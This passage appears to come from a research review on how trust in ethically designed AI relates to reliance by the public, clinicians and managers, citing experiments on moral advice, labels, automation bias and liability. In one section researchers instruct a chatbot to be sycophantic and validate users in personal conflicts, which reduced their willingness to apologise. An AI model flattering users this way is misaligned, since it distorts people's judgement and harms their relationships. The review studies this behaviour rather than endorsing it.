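Later work has examined what "similar values" means. People may share an adviser's reasons, its conclusion or both, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment that separates them. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, each with answers from three chatbots. For a participant who put family first, the answers to a dilemma like this could be:

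- keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children (same values, same conclusion);
- keep the family time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later (different values, same conclusion);
- take the promotion, because the extra money will support your family (same values, different conclusion).

When participants chose which chatbot they would ask for advice, they picked the one that shared their values but not their conclusion 40% of the time, the one that matched on both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only on the conclusion 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative they could accept.

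The result may have a simpler explanation. The researchers inferred each participant's "conclusion" from the questionnaire and never asked what the participant would do. A parent who values family highly may still want the promotion, and then the third chatbot agreed with her about both family and the promotion. The result is therefore better evidence that people care about an adviser's reasons than that they like advisers who disagree with them.

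Liking an adviser's reasons did not make people willing to depend on it. In the last part of the experiment, participants considered the same chatbots for new tasks, such as screening job applicants or responding to an apology, and could now refuse all three. They did so in 12% of choices about consulting a chatbot, 27% of choices about letting one draft a message for review, and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. The first and last figures can be compared fairly because they cover the same six tasks, while the drafting tasks were different. Participants also no longer preferred the chatbot that shared their values but reached a different conclusion.

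Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. By that definition, the answers about letting a chatbot act are better evidence of trust than the answers about whom to ask. A physician might ask a principled model about a patient who refuses treatment but still not let it change the care plan. Participants with stronger preferences between values were also more likely to refuse help. For drafting, the refusal rate was 16% in the third of participants with the weakest preferences and 41% in the third with the strongest. If clinicians hold their professional values strongly, they could be harder to win over than these participants, although nobody has tested this.

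Ethical reasoning can lower trust. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people distrust advisers who reason in a utilitarian way, accepting harm to some for a greater overall good. It also found that people expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans. Everett says in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends both on an AI's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning. Professional ethics sometimes requires utilitarian reasoning, for example when a hospital has too few ventilators and must give them to the patients most likely to benefit. A model that follows the hospital's rules in such a case could lose some users' trust by doing so.

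### When trust changes but influence does not

If reliance followed trust, people should be less influenced by a system when they trust it less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested this with 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a sycophantic chatbot, one that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI. A third group's notice added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

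The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered performance trust by 0.11. But users who saw these warnings were still about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends, as users who saw no label.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The warnings reduced users' belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from a very small increase to a reduction of about 0.2. A drop in trust of less than a fifth of a standard deviation would probably not change behaviour much anyway. The experiment does show that a lower trust score is poor evidence that users have become harder to mislead. The same reasoning applies to treating a higher score as evidence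 that they rely on a system more.

The warnings did not change users' ratings of how understood, validated and cared for they felt, and the researchers suggest that flattery may influence people through these feelings. If so, a caring manner could influence a physician in ways that a trust questionnaire misses. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict, yet people trusted them more than other chatbots. The paper also cites a study in which training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who trains a model to be caring therefore has to check that its advice has not become worse as its ratings improve.

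Experiments on moral advice show the same gap between what people think of an adviser and what they do with its advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 British adults six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants read either altruistic advice (keep the promise) or egoistic advice (take the higher price). GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed a philosopher had written it.

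Participants rated the adviser as far more reliable when the advice was altruistic than when it was egoistic, with averages of 73 and 35 out of 100, and also as more trustworthy. The reliability ratings were about *moral* advice, so they are not evidence that altruistic advice made the adviser seem more competent on factual matters. When both gave altruistic advice, participants found the philosopher more trustworthy than the AI, but they followed the two equally. Altruistic advice led to more altruistic answers than egoistic advice did, whether it was attributed to the philosopher or the AI.

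In a second experiment, 490 people first formed an opinion of a chatbot by asking it their own questions, which it answered either usefully or absurdly. For example, the absurd version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. Participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma. Participants changed their answers by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot's earlier performance made no detectable difference to the size of the change. After that one reasonable answer, the absurd version's rating rose to about zero.

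Egoistic advice moved people by 22 points and altruistic advice by 15, although egoistic advisers had come across as much less trustworthy in the first experiment. In a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and patently absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for the choice of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Landes and colleagues conclude that users judge each reply separately and accept it if it "seems good enough". This counts against the idea that a model's professional reasons will make its advice easier to check, because users would have to examine those reasons.

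The pattern also appears outside Britain. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI. They still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on duties rather than the greatest overall good.

These findings count against both the developers' promise and the halo prediction. If people follow moral advice whatever they think of its source, raising their opinion of the source will do little to increase reliance, warranted or unwarranted. But people can judge a promise to an uncle for themselves more easily than a drug dose. A nurse who does not know the drug has to depend more on the source, so its reputation may matter more to her. The dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so these experiments cannot show whether people followed the advice too much or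 too little.

### Certificates, labels and proofs

A hospital could also tell its staff that a system is ethical. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested something like this with 520 people recruited online in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an automated investment adviser or, in one group, to a human one. The automated adviser came with no assurance, a certificate or a mathematical proof. The certificate was from TÜV, a well-known German testing agency, and Tausch and colleagues describe it as a label for safe and ethical AI. Participants read that the certificate guaranteed proper processes but not correct results, and that the proof did the reverse.

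The two assurances therefore correspond roughly to integrity and ability, and neither made a reliable difference:

| Automated adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,700 |
| Certificate of proper processes | 3.06 | €54,500 |
| Proof of correct results | 3.04 | €56,000 |

The differences in trust and in the amounts invested were small enough to be due to chance. But participants who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better than those who got no assurance (3.30 vs. 2.95 on a five-point scale), though they had learned little about how it invested.

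News of the results had a much larger effect. Participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. Trust then differed by 1.25 standard deviations between the two groups, even though the message partly attributed the outcome to the market. Visible success can be a misleading guide to trustworthiness too. A manager whose AI-drafted budget happens to balance at year end may trust the next draft more, although the one-off grant is still in the wrong place.

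Participants with higher trust invested more, and trust explained about a quarter of the variation in the amounts. This is consistent with the certificate having no effect, because more trusting people may invest more with or without one. The money was imaginary, and people might read a certificate more carefully if their own savings were at stake.

A label can affect moral trust without affecting judgement. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to evaluate three scenarios. The label did not significantly change how people evaluated the scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" saw the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. Hatherley, who thinks developers should speak only of reliable AI, could cite this result as support, because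 the word "trustworthy" led people to attribute goodwill to a machine.

Other evidence on labels is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which AI trust labels raised trust and another in which they did not. One explanation is that labels help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy and do little when people already trust or distrust it. Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels that grade a model's accuracy and energy use. The interviewees' trust depended largely on how usable the labels were and how credible the issuer was. They disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify themselves. If a hospital writes its own ethics label, staff will therefore probably judge the label partly by what they think of the hospital.

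Experiments on labels also make sure that people see the label, whereas in practice a physician may never see the certificate that her hospital's purchasing department relied on. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which varied the approval and certification of an AI used to diagnose a rash, acknowledges that its results assume patients know about these features. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* uses a survey to relate people's worries about privacy, fairness and accountability to their acceptance of medical AI, but such associations do not show that removing the worries would raise trust.

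Users may respond more to ethical advice they can read than to a claim about its source. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared replies to 20 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, written by either GPT-4 or the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. A pilot study included 17 ethics experts, both academics and clergy, and 69 MBA students, the participants most like managers in any of these experiments. Without knowing who wrote each reply, participants as a whole rated the two sources about equally useful. When choosing between two replies, the MBA students picked GPT-4's 51% of the time and the experts 55%, neither reliably different from an even split.

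The main experiment used 642 members of the public. Before seeing any advice, participants preferred an AI to a human expert in 27.4% of dilemmas. A second group read both replies labelled by source and preferred the AI's in 46.8%. A third group read the replies without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% does not prove that good conduct wins people over, because the two groups answered different questions. The first group said whom they would rather ask, and the second said which reply was more useful. Someone can find a chatbot's reply more useful and still prefer to ask a person. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner, because both answered the same question about the same texts. Knowing that a reply came from an AI lowered the share of people who found it more useful by about seven percentage points.

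For four of the 20 dilemmas, the AI did worse once people had read its reply. These dilemmas, such as what to do about unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the others, and the columnist had given clear directions while the AI was more abstract. This is a small piece of evidence, found after the fact, but it suggests that users want ethical advice to tell them what to do. Listing considerations on both sides of every dilemma may not earn a model much trust.

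### Which links the experiments test

There is reasonable evidence that a caring manner or similar values can raise the public's trust ratings, and weaker evidence that certificates can. The evidence on reliance is thinner, but changes in what people thought of a system often made little difference to its influence on them. Ethical design may therefore bring both less harm from a halo effect than critics fear and less benefit than developers promise. It is unknown whether this holds for clinicians choosing a treatment or managers approving a budget.

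The table shows which of the four links in the developers' claim each main experiment tested. "Partly" in the second column means that participants reacted to a feature the researchers showed them, which is easier than noticing it during a shift. "Influence only" and "sum invested only" mean that the researchers measured reliance but did not compare reliance on right advice with reliance on wrong advice. A study can support a vendor's claim of well-placed trust only if it has a "yes" in the last column.

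| Experiment | Participants | 1. System behaves ethically | 2. User notices | 3. Trust rises | 4. Reliance fits the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, empathic system | 33, including four clinicians | No | Partly | Yes: it rose | No |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, similar values | 89 | No | Partly | Yes: it rose | No |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, stated integrity | 160 | No | Partly | Yes: it depended on the explanation | Yes, for calorie estimates |
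| *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* | 121 members of the public | No | Partly | Partly: choice of adviser only | No |
| Warning labels on a flattering chatbot | 2,610 members of the public | No | Partly | Yes: warnings lowered it | Influence only |
| Landes and colleagues, first two experiments | 189 and 490 members of the public | No | Partly | Yes: higher for altruistic advice | Influence only |
| Tausch and colleagues, certificate and proof | 520 members of the public | No | Partly | Yes: no reliable change | Sum invested only |
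| Dorsch and Deroy, "trustworthy" label | 478 members of the public | No | Partly | Yes: only benevolence rose | No |
| Meincke and colleagues, ethical advice | 17 experts, 69 MBA students and 742 members of the public | Partly: blind ratings of usefulness | Partly | Partly: preferences only | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues, right and wrong advice | 68 nurses and physicians | No | No | No: ethics did not vary | Measured, but ethics did not vary |

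## Allow for how clinicians already respond to AI advice

Some clinicians accept AI recommendations they should reject, and others don't use good ones. If ethical design raises trust without making users better at spotting errors, it will tend to help the second group and harm the first. Its value to a hospital therefore depends partly on how the staff already respond to AI advice.

### Why the starting point matters

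Suppose two physicians are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, each with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1. One accepts only advice that seems clearly sound, and the other accepts most advice. Their model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and accepting a wrong recommendation does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The hospital switches to a more considerate version of the model with the same accuracy, and each physician lowers her cut-off for accepting advice by half a standard deviation.

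| Physician | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, before | 400 | 32 | 528 |
| Cautious, after | 247 | 62 | 495 |
| Accepting, before | 127 | 100 | 527 |
| Accepting, after | 53 | 138 | 605 |

The two physicians began with almost the same total harm. The switch cut it by 6% for the cautious physician and raised it by 15% for the accepting one. The figures are invented, but the accepting physician's original acceptance rates (84% for right advice and 50% for wrong advice) are close to those Choudhury and colleagues found among nurses and physicians. If most users resemble her, a rise in trust ratings like the one the empathic system produced would be a bad sign unless users also got better at spotting errors.

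Real groups contain both kinds of user. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, and the gains were largest among those who had done worst on their own. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. So a hospital can't find out which kind of user it employs by asking clinicians how much AI influences them.

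### Physicians who followed a wrong label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system was wrong if they could see the results of their own decisions. Participants imagined treating a fictitious disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 labelled by an AI as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

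The labels did not help predict recovery, because recovery rates were the same in both groups. The drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment (105 participants) and had no effect on either in the second (118 participants). At the end, participants rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
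| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, every patient had a better chance of recovering with the drug, so the label harmed the patients it marked as having low sensitivity. If physicians had treated them as often as the others, about five more of the 30 would have recovered. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of all patients and afterward believed that it worked.

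Following the label only partly explains why they didn't learn. A physician who treats 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only three untreated, so she has almost nothing to compare. But in the second experiment, participants on average treated 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of both the treated and untreated patients recovered. Participants could have compared the two groups, yet they still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47 out of 100.

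After the 60 patients in the first experiment, participants rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitudes to AI reliably predicted how many patients they treated or how closely they followed the labels. An experiment of this size could miss a modest relationship, and Vinas and colleagues suggest that attitudes people don't recognise in themselves might still matter. Even so, a hospital would have learned little from using a questionnaire to find the physicians most at risk.

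The task was artificial. Participants had no patient histories, knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since doctors usually work with classifications that other people have tested. This argument justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing the results. The study also relied on participants in an online panel to report their own professions.

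No group received the same labels from a different source, so the experiments can't show that labels have more influence when they come from an AI. The team had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users who weren't told the labels came from an AI. Medical training gave the physicians no obvious protection against wrong labels.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Unlike the labels in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a language model's wrong advice can come with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the strongest randomised trial of such advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult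 their usual references and, if they wished, a recommendation from GPT-4o, now an old model. Half the physicians received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and in 76.1% with the flawed set.

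These averages understate the effect of an error, because three of the six cases in the flawed set contained none. If scores on those three did not change, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none. The flawed advice also had errors in half the cases, which would be unusual for a good model. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter, concludes from the trial that AI training made no difference, but the trial can't show this because every participant had the training. The trial does show that overreliance can remain substantial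 after 20 hours of training, even when physicians have ordinary references available.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated consultation advice from AI as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human. These results count against one argument for ethical design, that doctors are prejudiced against machines and need reassurance. Members of the public, by contrast, found ethical advice somewhat less useful when they knew an AI had written it.

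Equal adoption may still be inappropriate, since a physician who accepted everything from both sources would produce the same result. But if these physicians did not already trust AI advice less than a human colleague's, ethical design has no prejudice to correct in them, and any trust it adds would exceed what they give the colleague.

### Explanations affect physicians and patients differently

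An ethically designed model is likely to explain its advice more, because openness is a professional duty. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of the effects of explanations. Lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They received either an AI's prediction alone, the prediction with a written explanation from a language model, or example images of similar skin conditions.

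Among lay people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions. When the AI was right, predictions with explanations improved accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other kinds of help did. When it was wrong, they reduced accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone. Explanations also often made people more confident, including in wrong answers. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, although the study did not concern ethics.

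The physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with an explanation, but the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. Explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, giving them a better sense of when to be cautious.

The difference between the two groups matters because nearly all the evidence on caring and principled AI comes from experiments on the public. Those experiments may exaggerate how far a persuasive manner would sway a physician in her own field, but they may be a fair guide to how patients would respond if the hospital offered them the same model. The dermatology study covers only one visual task, though, and a physician with an unfamiliar problem may behave more like a lay person.

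### What experience protects against

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports results by radiologists' experience from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

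| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that reviewed only such cases would conclude that juniors and seniors used its model equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is a high error rate. Every group also saw ten correct suggestions at the start, so the study can't show how much the AI's early credibility contributed to these results.

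Other studies have mostly found the same. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast cancer assessment, found much less automation bias among residents with more training, although only 20 residents took part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that users defer more when advice is harder to verify. That could be why experience helps, since a senior radiologist can check a suggestion by looking at the scan.

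In the 2021 pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after seeing advice they believed came from an AI. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses for everyday cases from 73.6% to 86.8%. Wrong advice lowered correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points after wrong advice, so they were unlikely to seek a second opinion when they most needed one.

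### Advice that physicians leave unused

The best-known evidence of underuse is older. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the figures. Fifty physicians had an hour for up to six cases, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it.

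Physicians with access therefore missed most of what the model could have given them. They may have distrusted it, asked it narrow questions, or settled on a diagnosis first and used the model only to confirm it. A more principled model would help with distrust but not with narrow questions. To measure underreliance, the trial would have needed to record whether each physician saw the right answer and rejected it, and it did not.

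Training may have reduced the problem since then. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a trial of spoken consultations, cites later research suggesting that physicians gain more from a language model when they have training in AI or the model is part of a collaborative workflow. But the physicians in Pakistan who were misled by flawed recommendations also had training in AI. Teaching people to use a model more can expose them to more of its errors, so the benefit depends on how well they recognise those errors.

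### Sicker patients, lower trust

Trust also depends on the patient. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. The respondents included physicians, nurses and other staff, and 22 had used AI in their clinical work.

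| Patient | Clinicians who would trust AI recommendations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% | 63% to 85% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% | 35% to 60% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 32% to 57% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% | 32% to 57% |

The entire drop is between the stable patient and the other three, whose figures don't reliably differ from one another. The intervals account for the small sample, but not for the possibility that the clinicians who chose to answer were those with strong views on AI, or that staff at other hospitals differ. Some of the researchers were also running a trial of the decision-support system that supplied the example alerts.

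Lower trust in AI for sicker patients may be appropriate, because the best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error causes and how accurate the system is for those patients. The survey used hypothetical situations and recorded no decisions, so it can't show whether 44% is too low or too high.

The difficulty of the decision may matter as well as the danger. Darla and colleagues took five clinicians through a case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as the first fluids and antibiotics, and more open to it for complicated ones, such as adjusting fluids later. In the survey, however, antibiotic selection was the use that most respondents wanted (41 of 57). Clinicians' general preferences about AI are evidently a poor guide to what they would accept for a particular patient.

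Distrusting AI also doesn't necessarily make people better at finding its mistakes. Ashoo describes a simulation, published in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. Different people answered the Emory survey, but the two results together suggest that staff could report less trust in AI with sicker patients and still miss just as many errors.

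Designers can take some encouragement from the survey, in which 68% of respondents had ethical concerns about AI in clinical decisions and all of them rated transparency as important or very important. But when 11 clinicians compared versions of an alert, eight preferred the one that did not mention AI. Each pair differed in several ways, so the preference may have had other causes. If clinicians do prefer alerts that don't mention AI, a model that honestly identifies itself as AI could lose some acceptance. Darla and colleagues raise this conflict between transparency and acceptance, and say it needs separate study before anyone removes the word "AI" from an alert.

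### Agreeing for legal reasons

A physician may also accept advice she doesn't believe, because overruling it could count against her in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented two malpractice cases to mock jurors. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding on a brain scan and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second.

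In both cases, jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had missed the problem too, even though the injury was just as bad. Agreement with AI can therefore protect a doctor legally even when both are wrong. This gives a radiologist who thinks an alert is false a reason to order another scan anyway. Bernstein warns that such defensive medicine could raise costs and make patients anxious.

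The protection may not extend to every kind of mistake. Both cases involved a radiologist who failed to act, not a doctor who harmed a patient by following bad advice. The physician who gives adenosine to the woman with asthma could not safely use the model's recommendation as a defense. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, that says the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI. Bettelheim also cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who noted that people consistently regard physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

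Learning the AI system's error rate weakened the pressure, because fewer jurors then sided against the radiologist. Bernstein's group also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk. Both findings suggest a use for the duty of candour that doesn't depend on trust. A model that records its error rate for this type of scan might make a physician more willing to disagree with it. This is an inference, because the jurors saw the error rate as evidence in a trial, not in a model's output.

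In November 2026, the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would remove one reason for clinicians to follow AI advice against their own judgement. It could also make them less careful about checking the advice, if they came to feel that the manufacturer would be held responsible for any error.

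Researchers can easily mistake legal caution for trust, since both appear in the log as accepted advice. Experiments with fictitious patients carry no risk of a lawsuit, so they may underestimate how often physicians give in to an AI's alarm. To tell the two motives apart, researchers could ask physicians after each acceptance whether they would have done the same if nobody kept a record of the AI's advice.

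### Who trusts too much and who too little

Clinicians are most likely to trust AI too much when they have little knowledge to check its advice against. Junior radiologists, general practitioners looking at skin lesions and physicians facing an unknown disease all followed wrong output often enough to do serious harm. Physicians with AI training also trust a language model too much when it offers a plausible but wrong diagnosis. These users may also gain a good deal from correct advice, so keeping AI away from them is not obviously right. But the design would have to help them recognise doubtful cases, because one that only made them like the system better would probably leave their patients worse off.

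Too little trust is most plausible among qualified physicians who can diagnose a case themselves and are free to ignore the model. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes mainly from one trial of an old model, and physicians asking the model poor questions could explain part of the result. More trust could help here if the model is accurate and the physician's main problem is reluctance to use its advice.

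Whether clinicians see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision may matter as much as what kind of clinician they are. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* and the mammogram study, people saw the AI's output before deciding, and they followed it too readily. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people answered first, and those who were wrong switched to the right advice only about a third of the time. The order can't explain everything, since the general practitioners also answered first and wrong advice still misled many of them. But a hospital that moved the AI's suggestion from the end of a consultation to the beginning could turn underreliance into overreliance, even if the model's output stayed the same.

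We can't yet tell whether emergency and intensive care staff trust AI advice too much or too little, because they have reported their trust but nobody has compared it with their decisions. The same physician may also make both mistakes. She might dismiss a sound suggestion about a diagnosis she makes every week, then accept adenosine for the woman with asthma because she rarely sees the two conditions together. Before a hospital introduces an ethically designed version of its system, it needs to measure how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice from the current one, broken down by task and seniority.

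## Allow for how managers already respond to AI

Results from clinicians may not hold for managers, who often receive an AI's work as a finished draft that needs only their approval, like the manager with the flawed hospital budget. The experiment closest to this situation varied who managers believed had written the draft.

### Identical drafts from a tool, an AI employee and a person

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, and some organisations now give them a name, a job description and a place on the organisational chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay them. A human manager must approve each payment. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, 23%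 of whom worked for organisations that list AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

In January 2026, 857 of them returned for an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Participants had 20 minutes to review five drafts with deliberate errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets. One group read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and the rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. Within each profession, all three groups reviewed the same drafts.

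The accuracy score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really were errors) with recall (the share of all errors that the manager caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A manager who flags ten passages in drafts with 20 errors, and is right about seven, has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.47. That is close to the average in this experiment, so these experienced reviewers missed more than half of the errors whatever the label.

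Across the whole sample, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Its estimated effect on F1 was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03, so a large average loss of accuracy is unlikely. Most managers had noticed the label, since about 89% of those in the ALEX-3 group later remembered who had written the drafts.

The results looked different among managers whose own organisations list AI agents on a chart:

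| Outcome | Other organisations: tool label | Change with AI-employee label | AI agents on the chart: tool label | Change with AI-employee label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.49 | +0.02 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Errors caught | 42% | +2 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 45% | −3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 62% | +1 point | 51% | −9 points |
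| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

These figures come from a March 2026 draft, which reports the drop in F1 as a 16% fall in "error catching". HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same percentage for a version published in July. The share of errors caught fell slightly more, by about 19%.

Precision also fell, from 70% to about 62%. If the label had only made managers more lenient, they would have flagged fewer passages but still flagged the most obvious errors, so precision would probably have risen. The fall in both measures suggests they read less carefully, although the precision estimate is the less certain of the two.

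This is close to the predicted shift of responsibility, in which users check less without thinking more highly of the system. The label did not make managers more confident about signing off the drafts or more eager to adopt AI. Wiles told HCAMag that managers do not necessarily think the AI's work is so good, and that their attitude is "it's already not my job." One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI's mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." However, the researchers did not ask participants how competent they thought ALEX-3 was, so a halo effect could also have contributed.

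The requests for a second review are harder to interpret. When managers could ask for a review without risking anything, nearly all of them did, so the researchers added stakes. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. In organisations with AI agents on the chart, the AI-employee label raised requests by 44%, from 50% to about 72%. Wiles sees this as passing the work along. But the label also made managers' requests match their actual performance better, by about 17 percentage points. Managers who saw the label did a worse job, but they were more likely to ask for help when they needed it. Asking for help would save the hospital's budget only if the second reader looked for the one-off grant instead of assuming that the first already had.

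### How far to trust the subgroup

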